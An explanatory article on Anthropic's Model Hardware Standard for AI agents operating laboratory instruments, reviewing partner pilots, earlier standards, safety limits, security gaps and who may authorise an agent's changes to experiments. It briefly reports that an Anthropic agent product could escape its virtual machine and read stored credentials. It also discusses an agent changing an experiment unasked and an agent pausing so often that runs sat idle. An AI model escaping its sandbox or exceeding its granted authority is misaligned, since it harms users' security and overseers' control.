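# The Model Hardware Standard and the debate over whether laboratory skill limits biological misuse of AI

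## What is the Model Hardware Standard?

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a specification that lets AI agents operate programmable equipment in laboratories and factories. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, opened a research preview of it on 27 August 2026. The release is relevant to the debate about biological misuse because a common view is that the difficulty of hands-on laboratory work limits who can do harm with biology more than a lack of information does. People disagree about whether AI agents that can run the equipment will weaken that limit.

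A wet lab is a laboratory where people or machines handle liquids, cells and other physical samples. Much of the work is moving small, exact volumes of liquid between containers, which a robot called a liquid handler can do. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, observes the results and chooses its next step. For example, a model acts as an agent when it instructs a liquid handler to dilute a sample, checks the reading and decides to repeat the dilution, but not when it only explains to a user how to dilute the sample.

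In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses at least some experimental steps and machines carry them out. *AutoLabs*, a 2026 paper on automated chemistry, describes the full goal as automating the whole process, from searching the literature and forming a hypothesis to running the experiment with robots and interpreting the results. Working laboratories fall short of this in different ways. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, notes that one system may plan new experiments while a person still moves the samples, and another may run around the clock on a fixed protocol.

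Operational safety means preventing accidents, damaged equipment and spoiled experiments, while biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse of biology. A robot arm that stops before it hits a technician is operationally safe even if the experiment is meant to cause harm.

### Why laboratory instruments are hard to connect

A routine measurement, such as finding how much protein a sample contains, may require a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader, which takes optical measurements of many small samples held in one plate. Each machine usually has its own application programming interface (API), the set of commands that other software can send it. Researchers have to learn each API separately, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) explains, and the APIs are often incompatible. For example, one machine may support only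 Python code while another uses Java.

*LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of connections needed with and without a shared standard. If every pairing of *n* agents and *m* instruments needs its own adapter, somebody has to write *n* × *m* adapters. With a shared standard, each agent and each instrument needs only one connection, or *n* + *m* in all. For three agents and twenty instruments, that means 23 connections instead of 60 adapters. Writing adapters is considerable work even when a single program controls everything. A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, runs 28 devices of 16 types through adapters that its engineers wrote by hand.

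Anthropic began work on MHS with Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia that belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist there, told Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, that getting the parts of a complicated experiment to work together used to take weeks, whereas under MHS "each device connects once through one interface". Anthropic says that integrating a facility's hardware usually takes weeks or months, but takes hours or minutes with MHS. Those figures come from the company and its early partners. The demonstrations were not backed by an independent testing programme when *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* reviewed them in September 2026.

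### How MHS works

The central piece of MHS is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device such as a printer or webcam. The MHS driver gives every device the same basic commands, "read" to get a value and "write" to change one. For example, an agent using a water bath with a digital thermostat might read a temperature of 22°C, write a new target of 30°C, and keep reading until the water is warm enough. The same kinds of command can move a microscope's stage or adjust a laser. The driver also makes each device discoverable on the network in a standard format, so agents and other devices can find it without a custom translator.

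An agent that has never used a device needs to know more than its commands. It cannot infer from "write temperature" that the bath has a plastic lid that warps above 60°C. A person would find that in the manual or hear it from a colleague. MHS drivers therefore contain tags, in which users record such facts in ordinary language. Anthropic gives the example of a robot arm's weight, which an agent needs to know to move the arm safely. Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment.

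The driver uses the tags to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. For the water bath, the file might list one measurement (the water temperature), one setting (the target temperature) and one limit (no target above 55°C).

According to Anthropic, much of this information has until now sat in paper manuals, on a user's computer or in people's heads as tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from one another. It is also central to the argument that laboratory skill limits misuse. The robot arm is a modest example, because its weight is a plain fact that nobody had put where software could use it. That is much easier to write down than a practised technician's sense of when a sample looks wrong.

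The limits in the early reports all concern operational safety. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* reports a cap on the speeds and angles at which an agent may move a heavy robot arm. SiliconANGLE describes a laboratory that limits the strength of a microscope's laser because too much light can damage a sample. These limits apply equally to every experiment, harmless or not, so they do nothing for biosecurity, which Anthropic treats separately in a roadmap it is still developing.

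A driver also cannot check what people put into it. If the owner of the water bath forgets to record the lid, the file will not mention it. Anthropic overstates the case when it says the reference file gives an agent "everything it needs to know to operate the device". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* objects that a common driver cannot infer accurate limits, guarantee that the tags are complete or make a model understand fluid dynamics and the risk of collisions. Anthropic concedes part of this in the same announcement, writing that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight.

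An agent can send its commands by three routes:

- the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to software tools and data;
- the command line, where a program or a person types instructions as text;
- code files, which are programs that call the drivers directly.

Press accounts differ on how much MHS depends on MCP. In *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists*, Forlini (2026) describes MHS as built on MCP. Anthropic lists MCP as one of three ways agents can reach devices, and Buntz also reports that they can do so without it.

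### Deciding each step or writing a script

An agent can use these commands in two ways. It can control each step itself, reading a value, reasoning about it, issuing one command and then reading again. With the water bath, the AI model would have to run each time someone needed to know whether the water was warm enough. The agent can also write a short script that sets the target to 30°C, checks the temperature every ten seconds and starts the timer when the water reaches the target. The script then runs without the AI model.

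Anthropic recommends scripts for long tasks and for operations that have to run faster than a model can reason. SiliconANGLE notes that a script also costs less to run than a model that works out each adjustment afresh. However, scripts are less flexible. If something happens that a script's rules do not cover, the script would stop or carry on regardless, while an agent still in charge might respond sensibly.

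The two approaches are often used in sequence. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how far the beam had moved, and repeated this until it had learned how the adjustments affected the beam. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. The Italian software firm noze reports the same pattern in the early partner projects. Its *Model Hardware Standard* says the agent's job was to write a script that people could read and check, after which the agent was no longer involved. This affects how to interpret the partners' results, because a finished script's success rate doesn't measure how well an agent makes decisions during an experiment.

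### What existed before

Common languages for laboratory equipment are older than MHS. The most established is SiLA 2 (Standardization in Lab Automation 2), an open standard whose first stable version came out in 2019. Porr, Lange and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing a digital infrastructure for the lab using a central laboratory server*, used it to connect the devices of a biotechnology laboratory in Hannover. Under SiLA 2, a device presents its abilities as "features". A magnetic stirrer has a heating feature and a stirring feature, plus a mandatory feature that gives other software documentation on the rest. Each feature contains properties and commands, which are very close to "read" and "write". The laboratory equipment maker CETONI, in its *SiLA 2 Add-on*, uses the current temperature as its example of a property.

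The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) has a similar scope. It extends OPC UA, a communication standard from industrial automation, and was released in January 2024, according to the Society for Laboratory Automation and Screening's *OPC UA LADS*. The OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA* shows how LADS represents a centrifuge both as a set of physical parts with maintenance records and as a set of functions that software can operate. OPC UA, too, represents a device's settings as values that software can read or write.

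The basic commands and the idea of a device that carries its own description both predate MHS. MHS differs from the older standards in its intended reader. Zhu and colleagues argue that the older standards were all designed for conventional programs, in which the exact commands are set in advance. They say SiLA 2 has no way to state the physical safety limits of each function, reserve an instrument for one user, or match a goal in ordinary language to what the machine can do. They are promoting a rival protocol, which in June 2026 existed only as a design, but their account of the gap agrees with noze's. According to noze, MHS tries to add a device description that is written for an AI model and includes physical constraints and safety limits. Without the text of the standard, it is hard to tell whether MHS also lets an agent reserve an instrument.

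AI models had also run laboratory equipment before. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system built around GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. GPT-4 acted as the planner and could issue commands to search the web, run calculations, look up documentation and perform an experiment. It wrote code for a liquid handler and for a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory whose customers order or control experiments remotely.

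In one of the first tests, which were deliberately simple, Coscientist was asked in plain English to colour every other line of a plate, and it wrote instructions that the robot carried out closely. In another, it had to find which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid, and it succeeded after a hint about how colours absorb light. It then planned and ran two standard chemical reactions. When it got the name of a heating command wrong, it consulted the documentation and corrected the code. People still moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. In the cloud laboratory run, on a caffeine sample, the machine injected an air bubble along with the liquid. Boiko and colleagues took this as a sign that such laboratories need automated quality control.

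Coscientist had to search each manufacturer's documentation to learn how to use a machine. Zhu and colleagues consider that approach hard to extend to many instruments because it depends on the quality of the documentation. MHS replaces the search with a file in a common format. The use of MCP to control instruments also has a precedent. In July 2026, a month before the MHS preview, *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* described an agent that controlled a scientific instrument through MCP.

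Adoption could also set MHS apart, since its predecessors have been adopted unevenly. SLAS rates adoption from 1 (use in a single laboratory) to 5 (global use), and gives SiLA a 4 and LADS a 1. MHS is too new for a comparable score, but it started with support from well-known companies. Anthropic reports that Tecan is adding MHS support to its liquid handlers, Universal Robots plans to add it to its robots, and Amazon Web Services will support MHS in its software for connecting agents to physical devices.

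### Who can use it

Anthropic has limited the preview to a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers and invited others to join a waiting list. Forlini reports that a "handful" of laboratories and hardware makers, including the drug company Genentech and Carnegie Mellon University, used MHS during its development. The equipment must have a programmable interface, which many instruments lack, and Anthropic is working with manufacturers to build MHS drivers into such devices.

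MHS works with any AI model, including those of Anthropic's competitors and models that anyone can download. For now, Anthropic can therefore control who uses MHS only by controlling who gets the specification. It plans to give up that control after the preview by releasing the standard as open source, together with guidance on using it safely.

By early December 2026 there was no sign that Anthropic had released MHS as open source. Two days after the announcement, noze looked for a public specification, a licence and an official code repository. It found none of these, only independent projects that other developers had started in response to the news. In October, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, still cited MHS as a research preview. On 20 November, Anthropic's page still listed the open-source release as planned, with no date.

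## What did the agents do in the first laboratories?

Anthropic announced the preview together with results from six partners: Genentech, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington, Janelia, the quantum computer maker QuEra and the laboratory automation company Tetsuwan Scientific. The partners' accounts appeared with Anthropic's announcement, and QuEra and Tetsuwan also published their own. Two outside articles go through the results in detail, one by noze and the other a post on the elmerdata.ai blog, *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*

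The agents had very different amounts of control. At QuEra, the agent wrote a program that now runs without it. At Carnegie Mellon, the agent changed an experiment with no human input, while the agent at the University of Washington asked a researcher what to do.

### Setting up the equipment

The Janelia pilot mainly connected machines. Virginie Ruetten, who studies how sleep helps the body recover from stress, images zebrafish with a microscope rig that used to need seven programs from different vendors, started in a fixed order. MHS gave the rig one shared record of every device's state, which any program can read. Arco Bast had devised this method for his own microscope, and MHS grew out of it. According to noze, adding a camera to Ruetten's rig used to take days and now takes minutes. Neither outside article describes an agent making a decision about her experiments, so the pilot provides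 little evidence about whether an agent can replace a scientist's judgement.

Carnegie Mellon's machines were harder to connect. Its liquid handler, plate reader, robot arm and cameras ran on three computers with incompatible software. The arm accepted jobs only as files placed in a particular folder. The plate reader's software had no programming interface, so the driver used the same on-screen controls a person would, which partly gets around MHS's need for a programmable interface. The team wrote the drivers and the software that coordinates them in about eight hours. A vendor usually needs several weeks for such an integration, although that time may include testing and support that a research prototype can skip.

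Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, connected six instruments in under a week, including writing the drivers. He had tried to automate his work before and given up after weeks. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recounts that Song wanted automation because designing a protein on a computer can cost about one cent, while testing it at the bench takes about $100 and a week of labour.

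These are large savings, but specialists made them with their own equipment. Song and the Carnegie Mellon team could tell whether a driver was working correctly. The pilots don't show how long the same job would take someone who had never used the instruments.

### Adjusting an experiment during the run

Genentech used MHS for the BCA assay, a standard test of how much protein a sample contains. Claude had to find the best speed for the liquid handler to transfer water and a solution of bovine serum albumin, a protein from cow's blood that laboratories often use as a reference. An expert had transferred the same liquids on the same plate, and Claude tried to get as close as possible to the expert's result.

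Claude settled on speeds of about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the more viscous protein solution, which Genentech's automation experts considered reasonable. Claude's transfers matched the expert's much more closely for water than for the protein solution. The root-mean-square error, which measures the typical gap between them, was 0.016 for water and 0.181 for the protein solution. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect liquid.

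Claude did worse with bubbles. Viscous solutions foam easily, and the bubbles change the volume the robot draws up, interfere with its level sensors and distort the final optical reading. When the liquid handler reported an error caused by bubbles, Claude treated it as a software fault and retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more foam. The researchers had to tell Claude that the problem was physical and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed that advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson went into a set of reusable instructions for handling liquids.

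The episode is a small test of tacit knowledge. A technician who had seen a sample foam would probably not have stirred it again. Claude lacked that experience, but a short explanation made up for it, and later agents can read that explanation too. However, it had to come from someone who recognised the foam and knew how to deal with it. A user with no laboratory experience might have watched Claude retry the step without knowing how to help.

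Carnegie Mellon gave its agent a task with clearer feedback. The team measured a dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. Researchers get a range of concentrations by diluting a sample repeatedly by the same factor. The team used a coloured dye in place of a drug to make the test safe and easy to see.

Before the run, the team deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unresponsive device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. noze credits the limits built into the drivers, so the result would reflect fixed checks more than the agent's judgement. noze also calls six faults a small sample. A system that missed a third of such faults would still have about a 9% chance of catching six in a row. Because the team chose the faults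 itself, the test is also weak evidence of how the system would handle unexpected ones.

In the dye test, the agent started with a top concentration of 200 micrograms per millilitre. The signal levelled off at high concentrations, so the curve fitted the readings poorly. R², the share of the variation in the readings that the curve accounts for, was below 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The agent discarded the plate, repeated the test on a fresh one with the top concentration halved to 100 micrograms per millilitre, and accepted the second curve. According to the team, nobody intervened. Such experiments ran about three times faster with MHS than before.

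The researchers had designed the workflow to let the agent assess the curve and decide whether to change the range, though critics later disputed who should authorise such changes. The decision was fairly easy, because a single number showed that the first curve was poor, and lowering the top concentration is an obvious remedy when a signal levels off. A conventional script could have followed the same rule: if R² is below 0.9, halve the top concentration and repeat. At Genentech, by contrast, the agent could not tell the physical cause from the error message and needed help.

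### Asking a person

Song's agent at the University of Washington supervised qPCR, a method that copies a chosen DNA sequence through repeated heating and cooling and tracks how the amount grows. The agent watches the growth curve and, when it recognises a certain pattern, asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent halts the reaction and cools the instrument to 4°C. Song also built a dashboard for checking his instruments remotely and a system that passes plates between a robot arm and a liquid handler without collisions.

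Tetsuwan used qPCR to help a citizen science project measure pollution in San Pedro Creek in California. Tetsuwan's software, ResearchOS, lets a scientist write a step such as "spin at 15,000 rpm for five minutes" without naming a centrifuge. The software uses MHS to find a suitable centrifuge on the network and converts the instruction into that machine's settings.

During this work, a camera detected bubbles in a tube of reagent. The system looked for other connected devices that could help, and proposed removing the bubbles by spinning the liquid in a centrifuge, which was out of the robot's reach. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports, from Tetsuwan's own account, that the system sealed the plate and asked an operator over Slack to carry it to the centrifuge. After the spin, it asked the operator to carry it back.

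Tetsuwan's system responded sensibly to bubbles, whereas Claude at Genentech had made them worse. One likely reason is that the camera identified the bubbles directly, while Claude had only an error message to interpret. Tetsuwan's recovery still needed a person, but only to carry a plate and follow a message. Because an intervention can take so little skill, the number of human interventions is a poor measure of how much expertise an experiment still needs.

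In another project, Tetsuwan tried to predict how precisely its robots would dispense liquids. It measured 9,143 dispenses of four liquids under 1,508 conditions. About a third of the variation came from liquid evaporating near the edges of the plates, rather than from the robots' imprecision. The effect is well known, but its size surprised the company. To get a clean measurement, Tetsuwan had to correct for background readings, fill the wells to a constant volume beforehand, exclude bubbles and randomise the order of the dispenses.

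The final model predicted precision about 12% better than the manufacturer's specifications. Tetsuwan reported that most of the effort went into designing the experiment, not into the model. Somebody had to check whether the numbers measured what they were supposed to, because no machine had failed and no safety limit would have caught the problem.

### Writing a script that runs without the agent

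QuEra published the most detailed results, although its pilot involved no biology. Its quantum computers control atoms with lasers that must stay within roughly one part in a trillion of the right frequency. Vibration and changes in temperature or pressure constantly shift a laser's frequency, and a feedback system corrects it. A large disturbance can make the feedback fail, and the laser then loses its "lock" on the frequency.

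QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) explains why recovery is difficult. The laser can settle at a wrong frequency and look stable. To bring it back, an operator has to push a coarse control far enough to free the laser, ease off at the right moment to catch the correct frequency, and check the result against an absolute reference. This takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes, and the expert sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night.

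Four specialists had already written a script that copied the expert's steps in a fixed order. According to noze, it worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. QuEra then gave the problem to Claude on a test system with about $700,000 of equipment. Four instances of Claude shared the work. The first proposed an improvement, the second wrote it into the script, the third ran the script on the laser and recorded each step, and the fourth read the record and decided what to change. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times overnight.

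Claude's main improvement was to replace the fixed order of steps with a decision tree. The new script reads the instruments first and then chooses its steps. For example, if the frequency has barely moved, the script adjusts only one or two controls. By morning it was succeeding 96% of the time in development and taking about six seconds.

QuEra tested the finished script, with no agent involved, by disturbing the laser in seven ways, 100 times each. The script received no information about what had happened. It recovered the right frequency in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%. Simple faults took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds to correct, and the hardest took about 10 to 14. A condition of the test rig caused all five failures, and the script correctly reported each one. The laser also jumped to a wrong frequency on its own 43 times during the pilot and recovered automatically every time.

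The 99.3% is therefore the success rate of a conventional program that Claude wrote. A press release from QuEra (2026) makes this less clear by crediting the AI agent with the recoveries from real faults, although it also describes the software as "not a model making decisions at runtime". The comparison with 58% is also less exact than it looks, because a script's success rate depends on which faults it encounters, and noze does not say that the old script was run on the same 700.

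Although Claude ran experiments overnight at QuEra, engineers set the scope of the work, reviewed the steps and decided what would count as proof. The laser specialist Evgeny Ostroumov more than once stopped the agent from pursuing results that looked right but were wrong. Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware, much as it had failed to recognise foam at Genentech. It often paused for approval before actions it considered slightly risky, and some experiments stood idle all night because nobody was there to answer. QuEra said it preferred an overly cautious agent to one that was not cautious enough.

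The company then asked Claude to improve the lock itself, which depends on twelve linked settings that a specialist usually tunes by eye. Claude evaluated about 12,500 combinations, and the system reversed any change that lost the lock. The laser had been losing its lock 1.6 times an hour, but with the final settings it ran unattended for about 19 hours without losing it. QuEra also compared Claude's settings with a specialist's manual tuning, using a separate instrument that was not part of the search. The two were indistinguishable across most of the frequency range, but the specialist's settings left a noise peak near 220 kilohertz, which Claude's reduced about a thousandfold. Claude later tuned the laser at a second wavelength in one night. Unlike the recovery script, this tuning still needs the agent while it runs.

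Physicists have passed the know-how for this kind of laser from student to student for more than twenty years. QuEra concludes from the pilot that this know-how can now be encoded in a controller, and that any laboratory could build one in the same way. This is the pilots' strongest evidence that an agent can turn tacit knowledge into software.

However, the laser was unusually well suited to learning by trial and error. Each attempt was quick and used up no samples, the instruments gave a precise score, and the system could undo a bad setting. Few wet-lab experiments are like that. At Song's figure of $100 per protein test, 12,500 attempts would cost $1.25 million, not counting the week of labour per test. An agent in a wet lab would have to learn from far fewer attempts or rely more on what people tell it.

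### Where Anthropic's account differs from the partners'

Anthropic's descriptions of the pilots don't always match what the partners reported. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* found most of the differences below.

| Subject | Anthropic's account | Partner's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time four specialists spent on QuEra's earlier script | Several months | Two to three weeks |
| Effect of Claude's tuning on QuEra's laser | About ten times quieter | Noise cut by a factor of five |
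| Tetsuwan's precision model against the manufacturer's specifications | Better in 31 of 45 sessions, p ≈ 0.001 | Better in 33 of 45 sessions, p ≈ 0.003 |
| Tetsuwan's response to bubbles | The agent finds a centrifuge and sends it commands | A person also carries the plate there and back |
| Stopping qPCR at the University of Washington | The agent halts the reaction at the right moment | The agent asks a researcher and halts the reaction if told to |

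The two figures for the laser's noise may both be right, because they seem to describe different quantities. Anthropic's figure is for the error signal that Claude was trying to reduce. An optimiser usually does best on the measure it is optimising, so the independent comparison with the specialist is better evidence of how well Claude tuned the laser.

For the precision model, the p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if neither method were really better. Winning 33 of 45 sessions gives a p-value of about 0.0025, close to Tetsuwan's figure. Winning 31 gives about 0.016, so Anthropic's two numbers are inconsistent and Tetsuwan's are more credible. Both versions report the same 12% improvement.

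The last two differences matter more for the question of laboratory skill, because in both cases Anthropic's short description leaves out a person's role. A reader who saw only the announcement would think the agents at Tetsuwan and the University of Washington worked more independently than they did.

### How far the results carry over

The six partners had early access to MHS, and Anthropic chose which projects to present. The partners disclosed several failures, including the foam at Genentech and the idle nights at QuEra. But only QuEra reported a success rate over hundreds of repeated runs, and those runs used a finished script. Carnegie Mellon's unsupervised rerun was a single case. To judge how reliable an agent is in routine work, a laboratory would need to know how many runs the agent attempted, how many failed and how often somebody had to step in. *Who Gave the AI Control of the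 Laboratory?* asks for the same records, including any trials the partners left out.

The pilots' users were Genentech's automation experts, laser specialists and scientists who already worked with the equipment, not beginners. The pilots therefore did not measure uplift, the improvement that AI gives a person over the other resources available to them. That would require inexperienced people to attempt the same task with and without the agent. The foam at Genentech suggests that testing beginners could matter a great deal, since the agent recovered only because an expert corrected it.

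The partners also worked with forgiving materials (dye, water, a reference protein and DNA) and a laser, and none reported an experiment with living pathogens. A plate reader can measure a dye immediately, so an agent soon learns that a dilution was wrong. Living cultures can take days to grow and can die or become contaminated in the meantime, so a mistake may not show until long after it was made. The agents did best when they had fast, clear measurements to learn from, and the pilots do not show how they would manage without them.

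## What did critics say about errors, security and authority?

Some criticisms of MHS apply even if every user means well. An agent can make a physical mistake, an outsider can take over an account, and an agent can change an experiment in a way nobody approved. Anthropic and its partners have said a good deal about physical mistakes and much less about the other two risks.

### Physical mistakes

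Kaoutar El Maghraoui of IBM asked how anyone can ensure safety in settings where small errors matter. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that a wrong command from a model to a laboratory is more serious than a false statement in a text, because it can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

Checking the commands for errors doesn't solve this. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety controls in autonomous laboratories, points out that a model can write a protocol with perfect syntax that is still physically dangerous, such as one that makes two machines collide. Trained scientists prevent some accidents by noticing early signs, such as contamination or a reaction that is about to run out of control. An agent can react to such signs only if a sensor picks them up and the agent reads the sensor correctly, which Claude failed to do with the foam at Genentech.

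The main reply is that MHS does not depend on the agent being right. According to QuEra, MHS enforces each device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, "independent of the model". An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met, such as a centrifuge's lid being closed. If an agent tries to set the water bath to 80°C and the driver's limit is 55°C, the driver blocks the command, whatever the reason for it. Virginie Ruetten at Janelia values this independence in the cap on her microscope's laser.

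*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* calls this the right architecture, though it otherwise criticizes how the partners delegated decisions. noze reaches a similar view from software security, where developers often contain an unreliable agent by running it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer cut off from the real one. A virtual machine can't stop a robot arm from smashing a microscope lens, so noze concludes that the driver and human checkpoints must contain the agent.

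The protection depends on the quality of the drivers, and other designs control drivers more strictly. In *PUDA* (2026), a comparable system for autonomous laboratories, an agent can choose a named command and fill in its settings, but only code that people have reviewed can move the hardware, and the agent cannot rewrite that code during an experiment. Anthropic mentions no such review in its announcement and does not say whether anyone must check a driver's tags before the machine runs.

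There is little evidence yet of how well the limits work. According to noze, the six faults that Carnegie Mellon induced are the only published test of whether MHS blocks unsafe actions. QuEra reports that Claude tried roughly 12,500 settings on its laser and none made it jump to a wrong frequency. That is a good record, but it comes from one well-instrumented machine whose specialists had set the limits.

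Anthropic's other reply is to release MHS in stages. It is building safety evaluations with its launch partners during the restricted preview, and the guidance it has promised with the open-source release will include the findings. This order is sensible because partners can find missing limits before thousands of other laboratories rely on MHS. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published any of these evaluations, so outsiders can't yet tell what they test or how MHS performed.

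### Experiments that fail within the limits

A limit prevents only the damage its author anticipated. Suppose the water bath holds a protein that breaks down above 45°C. The 55°C limit, which protects the plastic lid, would still allow an agent to set the bath to 50°C and ruin the sample.

Failures of this general kind are common. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) reviews autonomous laboratories that work on materials such as gels and polymers. It found that they fail more often because the software's decisions become unreliable in physical conditions, and seldom because the software picked a slightly worse experiment than the best available. Agents propose mixtures that separate, clog the dispenser or set too early, and the equipment may be within its permitted range each time. The boundary between what works and what doesn't can also move during an experiment,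 and an agent may find it only by crossing it. A fixed limit set in a driver beforehand can't account for such changes.

An agent's goal can cause problems too. If the goal is to process more samples per day, skipping a cleaning cycle looks like an improvement. Every pump stays below its rated pressure, but traces of one sample end up in the next. Steps that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. A liquid handler can safely dispense either of two chemicals, but they may react violently in the same container. A driver that checks only volumes and speeds would allow both transfers.

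Several research groups have proposed ways to catch the dangerous combinations. *LabGuard* (2026) turns a laboratory's written rules into software monitors. If a rule forbids mixing two chemicals, the monitor blocks any transfer that would mix them, before the robot moves. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that first runs each plan in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory, and rejects plans that would overfill a container, cause a collision or combine incompatible chemicals.

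These checks still depend on someone writing the rule down first. They would also need an extra rule for every sample like the heat-sensitive protein, which is much more work than describing a machine once. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes monitoring the whole run, including long waits, so that the system stops safely when its measurements become unreliable. The proposal has not yet been fully validated on real hardware.

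A laboratory could probably add such checks on top of MHS, since they could examine each command before it reached the driver. *PUDA* recommends a similar division, with some constraints in the driver and others in separate checking software, interlocks, laboratory procedure or human review. But Anthropic has not said which of these a laboratory should have before leaving an agent unattended.

### Computer security

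The day after the announcement, eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had described physical safeguards but gave no details of five ordinary security controls:

- authentication, which establishes which person or agent is sending a command;
- role-based permissions, which restrict each user or agent to the commands its job requires;
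- network isolation, which keeps instruments out of reach of computers that have no need to contact them;
- driver integrity, which means that nobody has tampered with the driver;
- audit logging, which records who did what and when.

Device limits are a weak substitute for these controls, and partly depend on them. If someone changes the water bath's limit from 55°C to 90°C, the driver will enforce 90°C. Limits that work "independent of the model" protect against a mistaken model, but not against a corrupted driver. They also cannot distinguish an approved agent that sets the bath to 40°C from an intruder who does the same to spoil a colleague's samples. eSecurity Planet therefore advises security teams to treat such interfaces as critical control infrastructure rather than as one more software integration.

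The design of MHS makes some of these controls more important. The feature that lets agents discover equipment on the network could also help an intruder. A laboratory that checks every agent arriving through MCP would still have to secure the command line and the code files. The agent's own software may also fail to contain it. TNW had earlier reported that Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, could escape its virtual machine on a Mac and read stored credentials.

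MHS raises the question of how an AI agent proves who it is and what it may do with machines that can break things. The general question is still open for AI agents, so MHS cannot simply borrow a finished solution from elsewhere. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) compares the rules for AI agents with the early protocols of the internet. It reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an initiative on standards for agents, which has so far supported a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation and a request for comments on their security.

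Later documents do not seem to have filled the gap. noze found no written security model two days after the announcement, and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* found no independent security evaluation. Anthropic's page still contained nothing about authentication, permissions or logs in November. MHS may still have these features, since the specification is private and the preview's participants may have documents that nobody else has seen. But an outside laboratory deciding whether to prepare for MHS has no security documentation to examine.

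The missing detail on logs is surprising given Anthropic's general guidance to life sciences companies on adopting AI. In it, Anthropic says that software for regulated drug development and manufacturing needs validated systems, controlled changes and complete audit trails. It advises companies to build these in from the first day, because adding them later is costly and sometimes impossible without rebuilding. The guidance isn't about MHS, but some of the companies that Anthropic hopes will use MHS have to meet those requirements.

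*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* suggests that Anthropic or its partners could provide better evidence by testing how the system handles forbidden commands, conflicting instructions, out-of-date readings and agents that have had their access withdrawn. They should report the result of each test separately, as a share of the attempts at that test. A 95% success rate across experiments, for example, would not show whether an agent could still move the robot arm an hour after losing permission.

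### Who may change an experiment

Security and accurate limits do not settle what an agent may decide. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that permission to operate an instrument is different from permission to change the experiment. Laboratories already make this distinction for people. They can let a technician use the plate reader without letting them redesign a colleague's study. The two permissions are easy to confuse with an agent, because the same "write" command can carry out the dilution a scientist planned or a different one.

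The article's test case is Carnegie Mellon's dye experiment, which the agent changed and repeated without asking anyone. The article distinguishes three permissions there: to judge whether a measurement is good enough, to use another plate, and to change a setting partway through. A laboratory might reasonably grant one of these and refuse the others.

Because the dye was cheap, the answer mattered little. With other materials, an agent could use up an irreplaceable sample, or spoil the planned analysis by altering one group in a comparison, while every machine stayed within its limits. Repeating a test until it looks right can also mislead. If an assay is so noisy that only one plate in five gives an acceptable curve, an agent that keeps trying has a 67% chance of getting one within five plates, and a reader who saw only the last plate would think the assay was reliable. Carnegie Mellon's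 agent had a better reason to repeat its test, because the signal had levelled off, but a reader needs a record of the discarded plate to know that.

The article criticizes the published account for not explaining how the team decided which settings the agent could vary, how much material it could use, and when it would have had to call in a person. It does not accuse the agent of overstepping, since the workflow allowed the change, and it acknowledges that an expert would probably have made the same one.

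Other partners divided decisions between people and AI differently. The University of Washington's agent lets a researcher decide whether to stop a reaction. At Genentech, according to TNW, a scientist sent Claude a PDF of an experiment they had already designed, and Claude carried it out. MHS allows all of these arrangements without prescribing one. A laboratory setting permissions has to consider the physical effect of each command. Allowing every "read" command and restricting every "write" is not enough, because taking a measurement can use up material or expose a delicate specimen to light.

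### The cost of asking first

The obvious remedy is to make the agent ask before it does anything unplanned, though waiting for an answer can leave experiments idle overnight, as it did at QuEra. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* shares the company's preference for too much caution over too little, and observes that a block that holds until somebody answers is a working control. But laboratories want agents partly so that experiments can run while people sleep.

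Frequent requests also lead people to approve them by reflex. Approval is meaningful only if the person sees the relevant evidence, has time to consider it, understands the alternatives and can refuse. A scientist who gets a message on their phone at 3 a.m. may be able to refuse but lack the other three.

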